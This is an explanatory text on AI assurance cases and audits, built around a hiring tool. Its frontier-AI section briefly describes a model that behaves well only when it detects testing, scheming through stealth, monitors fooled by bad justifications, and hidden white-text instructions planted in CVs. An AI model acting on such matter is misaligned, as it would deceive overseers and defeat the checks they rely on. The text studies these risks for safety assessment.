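How much a small doubt matters depends on how much margin the rest of the case leaves. With 300 clean tests, the extra 0.04 percentage points push the total past 1%, from 0.99% to 1.03%. Twenty more clean tests would lower the bound to 0.93% and the total to 0.97%, and the retailer could then accept the doubt.

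*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for defeaters, covering why someone raised or dismissed each one, what they assumed and how much it could weaken the argument. Here the retailer has assumed that photographs will stay at about 4% of applications. If that share doubled, the total would pass 1% again, and anyone reading the record would know to reopen the question.

The same paper warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters. It is an open question whether answering an objection should only restore people's earlier confidence or raise it above that level. If it always raised confidence, the writers of a case could strengthen the case by listing weak objections and answering them all.

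### Assessing confidence in Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby assess a case in four ways. They judge whether its positive argument is logically sound and how probable its claims are. They also look for defeaters, a step they call dialectical examination, and assess residual risk by grading the doubts that remain.

The argument must be logically sound before anyone attaches numbers to it. At each step, the sub-claims and the side-claim together must entail the claim above. If they only strongly suggest it, either the step is wrong or a sub-claim is missing. Software can check that every branch ends in evidence or an acknowledged assumption, but people have to judge whether the reasons are good. Assessors should be confident that no credible new information would change the decision.

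They also have to judge how well the evidence distinguishes the claim from its opposite. The 300 clean results are about fifteen times more likely from a tool that misreads 1 application in 1,000 than from one that misreads 1 in 100. After a few hundred clean tests, another clean result is expected and adds little. Bloomfield and Rushby advise looking for a different kind of evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false.

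Only when the argument has passed these checks do they put probabilities on it. Suppose the assessors give each of the four sub-claims a 95% chance of being true. If the four are independent, the chance that all of them are true is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.8145, or about 81%.

If the four sub-claims are not independent, multiplying their probabilities may give the wrong answer, but the chance that all four are true still has a lower limit. Each sub-claim has a 5% chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false is at most 20%, the sum of these chances. It reaches 20% only if no two are ever false together. The chance that all four are true is therefore at least 80%, however they depend on one another. It could be as high as 95%, if they are either all true or all false.

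If one of the sub-claims turns out to be false, the top claim may still be true. The tool might read photographs well, for example, but the retailer no longer has grounds for thinking so.

Small doubts add up quickly in a longer argument. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried both calculations on a fragment of a case about hacking. The fragment had seven components, and each needed a probability of about 99.3% for the whole to reach 95%. They list independence as an assumption of both methods, but only the multiplication needs it.

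By August 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby had stopped recommending either calculation for general use because the answer hardly depends on the argument, as they explain in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025). Three sub-claims with probabilities of 90%, 85% and 80% can give anything from 55% to 99.7%, depending on how they support the claim above. The result is 55% when all three must be true and nobody knows how they are related, and 99.7% when each removes doubts about the same claim in its own way and their errors are independent.

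In one example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an automated analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two methods are independent, the remaining doubts of 5% and 10% multiply to 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. But if the assessors are only 90% sure that the methods are independent, the combined confidence falls to 89.5%, below the 95% from testing alone.

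Multiplication still works for the ranking tool, because the top claim needs all four sub-claims to be true. The assessors should judge each sub-claim assuming the earlier ones are true. If they give 95% each time, the product, about 81%, is exactly the probability that all four are true, whether or not the sub-claims are independent.

### Why a 95% bound is not a 95% probability

The "95% confidence" in the test's bound describes the test procedure, which a tool that misreads 1 application in 100 would pass only about 5% of the time. The retailer wants to know how likely it is that the tool's misreading rate is below 1 in 100, given that the tests found no misreadings. That probability also depends on how likely such a rate was before the test, so the 95% can't simply be used as the probability that the fourth sub-claim is true.

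Suppose each version the developer produces misreads either 1 application in 1,000 (a good version) or 1 in 100 (a poor one). The chance that a version with 300 clean results is good depends heavily on how often the developer produces good versions.

| Share of the developer's versions that are good | Chance that this version is good after 300 clean tests |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 63% |
| 1 in 2 | 94% |
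| 9 in 10 | 99% |

Every row has the same test result and the same bound. Anyone who reads the bound as a 95% probability is in effect assuming, probably without noticing, that about half of the developer's versions are good.

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a claim about confidence from confidence in a claim. The developer could include the 95% in the top claim, stating only that the test bounds the rate below 1 in 100 with 95% confidence. The last sub-claim would then be nearly certain, as it would be arithmetic that anyone can check. But the retailer would still have to decide how likely the tool is to be good enough.

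How strongly a test result supports a claim depends on how confident people already were in the system, as aviation shows. A catastrophic failure of an airliner's software should happen no more than about once in a billion flying hours, and Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that showing this by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. Regulators certify airliners anyway, because they already have good reason to think the software contains few or no critical faults. If they start out 95% confident of this, a given number of hours without failure supports expecting roughly ten times as many more. Evidence about how the developer works contributes to that initial confidence, so it affects how many more failure-free hours a test can support.

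### The dispute over numerical confidence

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA doubt that anyone should base a decision on a calculated level of confidence in an assurance argument. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), they collected twelve methods of calculating confidence and tried to make each give an absurd answer by altering its inventors' own examples. They succeeded with nine. Two of the other three had no worked example that they could reproduce, and the third had one that they could not usefully alter.

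In one example, a system had 21 hazards and the method scored the evidence for its safety at 0.80. Graydon and Holloway then made the evidence about one hazard strongly unfavourable, but the score fell only to 0.77 because good evidence about the other hazards hid the problem. Next they relabelled nineteen of the hazards as a single one, and the score fell to 0.08, although neither the system nor what anyone knew about it had changed.

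Another method gave 90.0% confidence that a system was safe when the assessors were 99.9% sure that their list of hazards was complete. When they were 0.1% sure, it still gave 86.4%.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these methods use a number to settle what logic should settle. In Assurance 2.0, assessors would reject an argument that plainly lacked support for one hazard before they calculated anything. Their method also multiplies the result by confidence in the side-claim, so serious doubt about the list of hazards sharply lowers the final figure.

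Bloomfield and Rushby are less convincing about how claims are divided. If two sub-claims with 95% and 50% confidence cover equal shares of the risk, the average is 72.5%. Splitting the stronger one into ten, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. They call the example contrived, since a tenth of a test campaign deserves less confidence than the whole. That is true, but assessors have to make that correction themselves, and if they forget, the formula still gives 90.9%.

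The reply also doesn't answer Graydon and Holloway's main complaint, that there is little evidence ordinary assessors get trustworthy numbers from a method when they use it. They found only one experiment with 31 master's students, which they thought encouraging but weak, and one survey of 21 safety experts. Bloomfield and Rushby offer a better argument for their formulas but no trial of this kind. They present the numbers mainly as a way to compare arguments and find weak points, and rough figures are enough for that. The retailer can't use the 81% for the ranking tool to decide whether to buy it, but can use the same calculation to see that raising a single sub-claim from 95% to 99% would lift the total only to about 85%.

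Barrett and colleagues tried to make the inputs less subjective by asking 50 copies of a small language model to estimate how likely various objections were to succeed. Repeated runs agreed closely, and the method was better calibrated than a public forecasting site on a selected set of forecasting questions. But agreement between runs is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate, because, as Graydon and Holloway had pointed out, a method that always reports medium confidence is also perfectly repeatable.

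### Cases that confirm what their writers already believe

The Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) recounts that Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It was full of errors, missed the key dangers and was in effect a paperwork exercise. Its writers set out to document that the aircraft was safe when they should have asked whether it was.

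The engineer Nancy Leveson, the best-known critic of safety cases, thinks the method itself encourages confirmation bias, because people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further and says research has shown that producing a case free of this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible.

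Accounts differ on how far the Nimrod review blamed safety cases as a method. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* says the review named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. In the passages that *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* quotes, Haddon-Cave condemns one particular safety case and wants future ones to concentrate on managing risk. These passages suggest that the problem was how people had used the method, but a method so easy to misuse needs some safeguards.

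Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, consider confirmation bias a credible objection but say others rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write a case only when development is over. The usual protection against confirmation bias is to assign someone to attack the case. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a trial, in which the prosecution and defence are both biased and the court learns from their dispute. They want challenges from the team itself, then from colleagues who did not work on the case, and finally from outsiders. They cite a missile defence system whose outside reviewers discovered that it might launch a missile inadvertently.

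The comparison with a trial assumes that both sides can see the evidence. An opponent who gets only the finished document can find contradictions in it, but is unlikely to learn of a test the developer left out.

Even a well-made case may not make the system any safer. There is little direct evidence on this, and it would be hard to collect because accidents are rare and companies generally keep their safety arguments confidential. Habli and colleagues reply that one could raise the same doubt about any safety activity. The alternative, detailed safety rules, also has a poor record. In the 1970s a British government committee found that such rules encouraged people to comply without thinking and were often out of date by the time they took effect, which is part of the reason Britain turned to safety cases. For the retailer, a more modest benefit is easier to see. Somebody had written down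 that the tests resembled real applications, so a recruiter could disagree, and that brought the photographs to light.

### How developers argue that a frontier model is safe

According to Feakins and colleagues, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build some of the most capable general-purpose models, include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024. Much of the published work on safety cases consists of templates and sketches.

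Barrett and colleagues describe three kinds of argument. In an inability argument, the developer says that the model cannot cause the harm. In a control argument, the developer says that the model could cause the harm but safeguards prevent it. In a trustworthiness argument, which others call an alignment argument, the developer says that the model could cause the harm but people can rely on it not to. Similarly, if an applicant hides instructions to the ranking tool in white text, the developer might argue that the tool cannot detect the text, that a filter removes it, or that the tool reads it and reliably ignores it.

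Inability is the simplest argument to make, as long as the model does lack the capability. The evidence is a set of tests that the model fails, and the main defeater is that a more skilful tester, or one with more computing power, would have got better results from it. Barrett and colleagues chose hacking as their example in early 2025 because they thought a good inability case would be needed soon. The argument no longer holds for the strongest models, because by the summer of 2026 Claude Mythos 5 and others had broken into real systems during tests.

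A control argument can assume that the model has harmful aims, so it does not require anyone to trust the model. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) endorses an approach that makes this assumption and offers no alignment argument. The weak point is the safeguards, since a monitor may accept a bad justification, as Anthropic's monitor probably would have.

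Trustworthiness is the hardest claim to support with present evidence. Good behaviour in a test is a reason to trust a model only if the model behaves the same way outside the test, and a model that detects when it is being tested may behave differently.

Real cases mix these arguments. The hacking template includes the claim that the model poses no risk of new kinds of attack. The version that Barrett and colleagues examined supported this claim partly with an emergency plan to detect a new kind of attack within one day, update the safety case within five and take the model offline within one more. For illustration, they put the three stages' chances of success at about 48%, 81% and 56%. Each stage depends on the one before, so Bloomfield and Rushby multiply these figures and get about 22% for the whole plan. A plan to withdraw the model only limits how long the harm lasts, so readers should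 judge it as a safeguard rather than as evidence that the model lacks an ability.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component* reports a similar gap in a case called RobotCorp. One branch relied on the claim that a model without stealth and awareness of its own situation could not do harm by scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims). Nobody had shown that every route to harm required those abilities. The full case closed the gap by examining each route and adding safeguards.

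Feakins and colleagues object more broadly that frontier developers tend to begin the safety argument when the model is finished, and say it is safe because their tests found nothing wrong. In aviation, they say, an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights are only one part of the argument. They want the case for an AI model to start before training and to cover decisions such as the choice of training methods. They warn that a case written only to support a release could become the "paper safety" that critics found in the Nimrod affair.

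The comparison between AI models and aircraft has a limit, because engineers understand how a wing carries a load far better than anyone understands how training produces a model's behaviour. A record of careful decisions is therefore weaker evidence for a claim about a model than for one about an aircraft. But it would still show, for instance, whether a developer had trained the model on material from the tests.

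### When the model changes

If the developer of the ranking tool replaces the language model inside it, the third sub-claim becomes false and the top claim immediately loses its support. The diagram shows how much work there is to redo. The comparison between test applications and real ones still holds, because it concerns the applicants. The developer has to run the 320 tests again, and the retailer has to confirm that it has the new version. The trial of the checkers also needs to be reviewed, because recruiters who are good at spotting a missed forklift licence might overlook a new kind of error, such as a licence that the tool has invented.

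In Kapusta and colleagues' framework for the US Department of Defense, a system stays assured only through continuing work, with new checks at set intervals or whenever something important changes. This is harder for systems that remember past work, because they can change without a new version to prompt another check. Richard and colleagues examined 240 documented testing practices and found eight underlying assumptions, including that behaviour is repeatable and that evidence stays current. Systems that remember past work weaken all eight. Richard and colleagues conclude that broad claims about a whole system are out of reach for now, but that narrower claims, such as those about a system that stays within a defined set of tasks, remain possible as methods mature.

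Monitoring can also update a case between versions. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes a way to revise confidence in an argument while the system is running. For the ranking tool, simple counting would be enough. Suppose recruiters check 280 live applications, bringing the total with the tests to 600, and find one misreading. The 95% upper bound on the misreading rate is then about 0.8%, so the evidence still supports the top claim. A second misreading would raise the bound to just over 1%, and the retailer would have to stop relying on the claim until it had more evidence.

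The case doesn't have to cover the whole year at the start. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how confidence in a new type of airliner can at first cover only a few aircraft for a few months, then extend as they fly without critical failures. The retailer could start with the vacancies at a few shops, have recruiters check every application there, and widen the claim as the results come in.

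## How an audit reaches its conclusion

The retailer's contract requires the developer to compare the ranking tool's results for women and men before it releases each new version. After a year, the retailer sends an auditor to find out whether the developer has done so. This is a second-party audit, but an independent auditor would follow much the same steps.

### From scope to follow-up

The auditor and the retailer first agree what the audit will examine, in this case the developer's release process over the past twelve months. No later step can make up for a scope that is too narrow. This scope leaves out the recruiters, so the audit can't reveal that they stop reading after twenty names. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole system or company by one part of it. It proposes audits of the companies that build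 the most capable models, covering even models that a company uses only internally, because those can also cause harm.

The next step is to set the criteria. "Compare results for women and men" is a weak criterion, because a developer could compare 30 applications, find a gap of 20 points, release the version anyway and still comply. Before the work starts, the retailer and the developer should agree on how many applications a comparison needs and how large a gap should stop a release.

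Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules of a New York City law on hiring tools leave the auditor to choose how to get access to the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Under such rules, two auditors could examine the same tool and reach different conclusions without either making a mistake. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, argue that audits should use standards set in advance, as they do in other industries. Brundage and colleagues are more concerned with who sets the standards. They want auditors to be able to define their own measures, because a company left to choose would prefer tests it expects to pass.

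The auditor then plans which records to read, whom to interview and what access to request. For a frontier developer, Brundage and colleagues list the model's internal workings, the training process, records of the company's decisions and interviews with staff. If some material is too sensitive to hand over, they suggest that a few members of the audit team read it on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor also needs a right to the evidence. If the retailer's contract doesn't entitle its auditor to see the test logs, the developer can refuse to share them.

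Auditors rarely have time to read everything, so they take samples. Suppose the developer released 40 versions during the year and has no record of a comparison for four of them. If the auditor draws ten versions at random, there is about a 30% chance that the sample will include none of the four. Drawing 21 would reduce this to about 4%. Both figures assume that the auditor draws from a complete list. If the developer supplies the list and leaves out an emergency release that nobody tested, no sample will include it. The auditor can guard against this by comparing the list with the version numbers in the retailer's own system.

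For each version in the sample, the auditor compares the record with the criteria and notes whether it conforms. A tidy record doesn't prove that anybody ran the test, so the auditor might also rerun one or two comparisons to see whether the figures agree.

The auditor must then judge which departures from the criteria are material, meaning that they could change the decision of somebody who relies on the report. The retailer might stop using the tool if the developer skipped the comparison for a version that replaced the language model, but would hardly care if that version only changed the colour of a button. Departures that are minor individually can also be material together, for example if they all happened because one manager approves releases without reading the results.

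Materiality is harder to judge for AI than for accounts. Accountants can express most errors in money, and often start from a threshold such as 5% of a company's profit. AI auditors have no common unit for adding a missed forklift licence to a gap between women and men. Materiality also depends on whose decisions count, because the retailer may consider an error small when the applicants it affects do not. For example, if half of the retailer's 20,000 applicants are women, a fall of one percentage point in the share of women whom the tool places in the top fifth affects 100 women a year.

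Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state the scope, the conclusions, the reasoning, any recommendations and the level of assurance (accountants offer two, limited and reasonable). The company should be able to correct factual errors in the draft, but not to influence the conclusions. Readers can easily infer too much from even a careful report. For example, a finding that the developer compared results for women and men before every sampled release does not mean that the comparisons showed no bias.

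Finally, somebody has to act on the findings. The developer needs to run the four missing comparisons and find out why staff skipped them, and the auditor should return later to check that staff have stopped skipping them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an assumption behind audit findings can stop holding within days or weeks, and they want the findings to lapse when that happens, as Richard and colleagues do for test results.

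### The audit risk model

Accountants have a simple model for deciding how much checking an audit needs:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that a material problem exists and the auditor fails to find it. Inherent risk is the chance that the problem would arise if the organisation did nothing to prevent it. Control risk is the chance that the organisation's own checks then fail to prevent or correct it. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. The auditor can only estimate inherent risk and control risk, but can reduce detection risk by doing more or better work.

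Suppose the auditor wants an audit risk of at most 5%, and puts inherent risk at 0.8 and control risk at 0.5. Detection risk may then be at most

0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.125, or 12.5%.

If four missing comparisons out of 40 count as a material problem, the auditor needs to sample at least 16 versions, which leaves just under a 12% chance of missing all four. If the developer had no checks of its own, control risk would be 1 and detection risk could be no higher than 6.25%, so the auditor would have to sample 20 versions.

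The 5% is the chance, before the audit, that there is a material problem and the auditor misses it. The chance that a clean report is wrong is higher. Before the audit, there was a 40% chance of a material problem and a 60% chance of none. An auditor who misses one problem in eight and never raises a false alarm will give a clean report in 65% of cases: the 60% with no problem and the 5% with a missed one. A clean report is therefore wrong in 5 out of 65 cases, or about 7.7% of the time.

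For AI systems, all three factors are hard to estimate. Accountants have long experience of how often companies misstate their sales or stock, yet even they often rate these risks only as "high", "medium" or "low". An auditor of hiring tools could look at published bias audits to see how often tools favour one group, but employers with good results may be more likely to publish. Control risk is easier to measure. Planted faults can show how often the developer's release check fails, just as they can show how good a red team is. A colleague could test the auditor in the same way to estimate detection risk.

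A more serious difficulty is that the developer and the auditor may miss the same problems. The audit risk model multiplies control risk by the chance that the auditor misses a problem *that has already got past the developer*. If both test the tool only on typed CVs, both will miss a fault in reading photographed ones. Detection risk for that fault is then close to 100% rather than 12.5%, and the audit risk is about 40%. Detection risk also rises if an AI model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, because it will do so for both the developer and the auditor.

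The model is therefore more useful for planning an audit than for reporting its result. Even rough estimates show where more work would help. The auditor of the ranking tool would gain more from different test material than from more of the same.

### Governance, model and application audits

The retailer's audit examines how the developer designs, tests and releases its products, so Jakob Mökander and colleagues, who wrote about auditing large language models, would call it a governance audit. In their scheme, a model audit examines a language model's capabilities and limits before others build on it. An application audit examines a product built on the model, including its effects in use.

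All three kinds of audit could apply to the ranking tool if the developer built it on another company's language model. That company might be well run and its model might do well in tests, but the tool could still rank women too low because the developer had trained it on biased hiring decisions. Only an application audit would find this bias. But it might not show whether the bias came from the model or from the developer's own training, which the developer would need to know to correct it.

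Kim and colleagues cite Mökander's observation that researchers who study process audits and those who study technology audits have little to do with one another. Mökander argues that an effective audit has to link the two approaches.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 is based on a governance audit. The standard requires an organisation to adopt a policy on AI, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, choose measures to control those risks, and check through internal audits that the measures work. The organisation must also correct problems and show that its senior managers regularly review the whole arrangement.

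An outside certification body audits the organisation in two stages. Its auditors first read the documents to see whether the organisation is ready, and then check whether staff do what the documents describe. Before it gets the certificate, the organisation must deal with any major nonconformity, meaning one that casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its aims. The auditors come back every year for a shorter check, and the organisation must renew the certificate after three years.

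The certificate applies to the management system, not to any AI product, and does not establish that the ranking tool is accurate, fair or lawful. The standard requires the developer to assess the risk of bias but lets the developer decide how much is acceptable. A developer whose policy allowed a ten-point gap between women and men could follow that policy and keep its certificate. Kim and colleagues count ISO/IEC 42001 among the guidance intended mainly for organisations' internal use.

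A certificate may also cover less than a buyer assumes. A large developer might certify only one office or product line. The retailer should therefore check that the certificate covers the team that builds the ranking tool, and ask what limits on bias the developer has set for itself.

### A bias audit under New York City's law

Suppose the retailer also hires for shops in New York. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) forbids employers to screen candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The auditor must have had no part in developing, distributing or using the tool, and must not work for the employer or the developer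 or have a financial interest in either. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

To calculate the required impact ratios, the auditor first divides the number of people selected in each group by the number who applied, which gives the group's selection rate. The auditor then divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group.

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
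|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 200 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Women | 400 | 120 | 30% | 0.75 |

American regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The women's ratio of 0.75 is below that, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. It requires the retailer to publish the figure, then allows it to keep using the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and an applicant's lawyer could use the published ratio as evidence.

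The ratio is also imprecise. With samples of this size, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.90, so the true ratio could be above or below 0.8. Even so, a difference of ten points between men and women is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The auditor has to repeat the calculation for seven categories of race or ethnicity and for the 14 combinations of these with sex, which makes 23 ratios including the two for sex. Some groups will be tiny. In the city's invented example, an employer has 168 applicants, including two groups of only four people. In a group of four, one person's result changes the rate by 25 percentage points. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any category with less than 2% of the data, but four people out of 168 are 2.4%, so this exception doesn't cover either group.

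If a tool scores people rather than selecting them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. *Local Law 144: A Critical Analysis of Regression Metrics* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) argues that this measure cannot reliably detect bias, because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. Suppose 250 of the 500 men and 200 of the 400 women score above the median. Both rates are 50%, so the impact ratio is 1.00, and the retailer could publish that figure and comply fully with the law. But its recruiters seldom read beyond the top fifth of the list, which could contain 130 men and 50 women. That is 26% of the men and 12.5% of the women, a ratio of 0.48.

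An auditor can do more than the law requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam et al., 2024) adds criteria for how the company governs its tool and assesses its risks. Lam and colleagues, who have carried out audits under the law, consider a purely mathematical view of bias insufficient. But employers who want only to comply have no reason to pay for the extra work.

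The retailer might even conclude that the law does not apply to it. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The retailer could argue that the ranking only sets the order in which recruiters read applications, and that recruiters judge each one on its merits. But nobody reads the applications near the bottom, so the ranking alone decides their outcome.

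### Few employers publish an audit

In the first large check of compliance, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices in October and November 2023. Each student spent up to 30 minutes on an employer, as a determined job seeker might. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit.

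These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided the law did not cover theirs. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up message, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the law required one. Their sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops and warehouses.

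The main fault here is in the law's criteria for which tools it covers. Two employers can use the same software, but only one may have to get it audited, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Wright and colleagues want the law to cover any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios published in these reports were below 0.8. Wright and colleagues could not establish why, but suspect that employers held back bad results. Auditors in a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a good financial reason to withhold a bad result. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit based on a published ratio could cost much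 more.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each for a particular tool and kind of job. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8.

This finding and the earlier one can both be true because Wright and colleagues counted ratios and Gerchick and colleagues counted audits. If 9 in 386 ratios are low and the low ones are scattered at random, about 42% of audits with 23 ratios will contain at least one. Even a fair tool will produce some low ratios by chance in small groups. An auditor therefore has to judge which low ratios are material, although the law does not require that judgment.

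Missing data are a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered those with complete data. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. Suppose another 100 people applied to the retailer without stating their sex. If all 100 were women, the women's selection rate would be 24% (120 out of 500) if none of them was selected and 44% (220 out of 500) if all of them were. With the men's rate held at 40%, the impact ratio could be anything from 0.60 to 1.10.

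When Gerchick and colleagues did this for the real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

Some audits had little connection with real hiring. The law allows invented test data when there is too little real data for a statistically meaningful audit, and 16% of the reports relied on such data. One auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, and another used data in which every group had the same selection rate. The rules also let employers pool their data, so readers often could not tell how much came from the employer named in the report. An auditor with better access could fill some of these gaps, but because the law permits pooled data, an employer can comply fully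 and still publish figures that reveal almost nothing about its own hiring.

### What the auditors said

Auditors describe trouble with access and criteria. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other specialists between July 2023 and January 2024. The law puts its duties on employers, but the data and the software often belong to the developer. Interviewees said that developers cited trade secrets or that confidentiality agreements blocked access to what they needed. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a developer to get the data. If the ranking tool's developer refused to cooperate, the retailer would pay the fine.

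The same auditor said that the guidance hardly mentioned how to choose the data, so anybody acting in bad faith could easily pick rows that gave excellent results. Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, although the rules forbid it. One client had no data on sex and assumed a 50/50 split because that is roughly the split in the American population.

The interviewees also disagreed about what an auditor's role is. Some advised clients on how to reduce the bias they had found, while others thought that an auditor who gave advice was no longer independent. Some employers had another department carry out their early audits, on the grounds that it was independent enough. Groves and colleagues call for standards of practice for auditors and a public body to oversee them. Not every firm that had published audits agreed to take part, so the interviews may not represent the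 market.

### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it ineffective. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had looked at the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

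The Comptroller's staff found problems in audits that the companies had already published, so better access would not have helped much. According to DLA Piper, the department had not used its own formal workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office. The fault was in enforcement, although vague criteria may have made some problems harder to recognise.

The review itself left out employers that had published no audits, the much larger group in the students' search. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits. Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that sells audits under the law, so they would gain from stricter enforcement.

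The department reportedly accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints properly and to ask for demonstrations of the tools. It declined to research why it received so few complaints, to look for offenders without waiting for a complaint, or to fully investigate all the potential problems the Comptroller had found. The department said it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it relies on complaints, most of which may never reach it, so it would be unlikely to see such evidence even if non-compliance were widespread.

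Wright and colleagues say the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller's office considers proactive enforcement lawful but rarely used. Both views could be partly right, because the department needs no special power to read employers' websites but may need access to a company's internal records to find an undisclosed tool.

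### Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires a much broader kind of audit. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that very large online platforms must undergo audits of their compliance with the Act. These have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and search engines of that size have the same duty. Both must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. It covers the company's procedures as well as its technology, including the systems that recommend posts and videos to users.

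The Act avoids two weaknesses of New York's law. The platform has to give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, so it cannot refuse on the grounds of a developer's confidentiality alone. The auditor must also reach an opinion, which can be positive, positive with comments or negative. For either of the last two, the auditor recommends changes, and the platform has one month to adopt them or explain in writing why it will not and what it will do instead. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act.

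The Commission's rules for these audits use the accountants' model of inherent, control and detection risk. The model works best for duties that an auditor can check directly, such as keeping a public archive of advertisements. The auditor can sample advertisements that ran on the platform, look for them in the archive and calculate the chance of missing a material gap, much as with the developer's release records.

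Other duties are harder to audit. A platform must assess "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or public health, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. An auditor can establish that the platform wrote the assessment and took the measures. To judge whether a change to the recommendation system was effective, the auditor also needs a measure of the harm and a view of how much is acceptable, and the Act provides neither. The auditor has far better access than auditors in New York, but the criteria are the weak point.

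The New York interviews are a poor guide to how auditors handle this because they included none of the management consulting firms offering audits under the European law. Groves and colleagues note that those firms were not doing bias audits in New York at the time.

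## Where the line between assurance and audit is drawn

The retailer now has an assurance case for the claim that the ranking tool will misread few applications next year, and a bias audit showing how often the tool selected women and men. Most writers on AI policy treat an audit as one way of providing assurance, but one recent account separates the two more sharply, by what they examine, when they happen and what they are for.

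### Audit as a part of assurance

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a government agency that works on telecoms and internet policy, takes the common view that an audit is "an assurance tool". NTIA's *Glossary of Terms* (2024) defines AI assurance as the product of practices that can give justified confidence that a system works in a trustworthy way and as claimed. An audit evaluates performance, process or both against transparent criteria, and is distinguished by its precision and independence.

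NTIA accepts that a company can audit its own system, but uses "audit" only for independent evaluations, to keep audits distinct from other checks. The developer's review of its own testing is therefore not an audit in NTIA's sense, though ISO would call it a first-party audit. NTIA also defines an audit more broadly than a conformity assessment, which demonstrates that something fulfils specified requirements. An auditor may check just the developer's claims, or may also report problems the developer never mentioned, such as the tool penalising career breaks.

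Accountants similarly treat audit as one kind of assurance. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) wrote for the profession, defines an assurance engagement as one in which a practitioner gathers enough evidence to state a conclusion that raises other people's confidence in a measurement or evaluation against criteria. ICAEW explains that the framework behind this standard covers audits of financial statements, reviews (a lighter check) and other assurance engagements.

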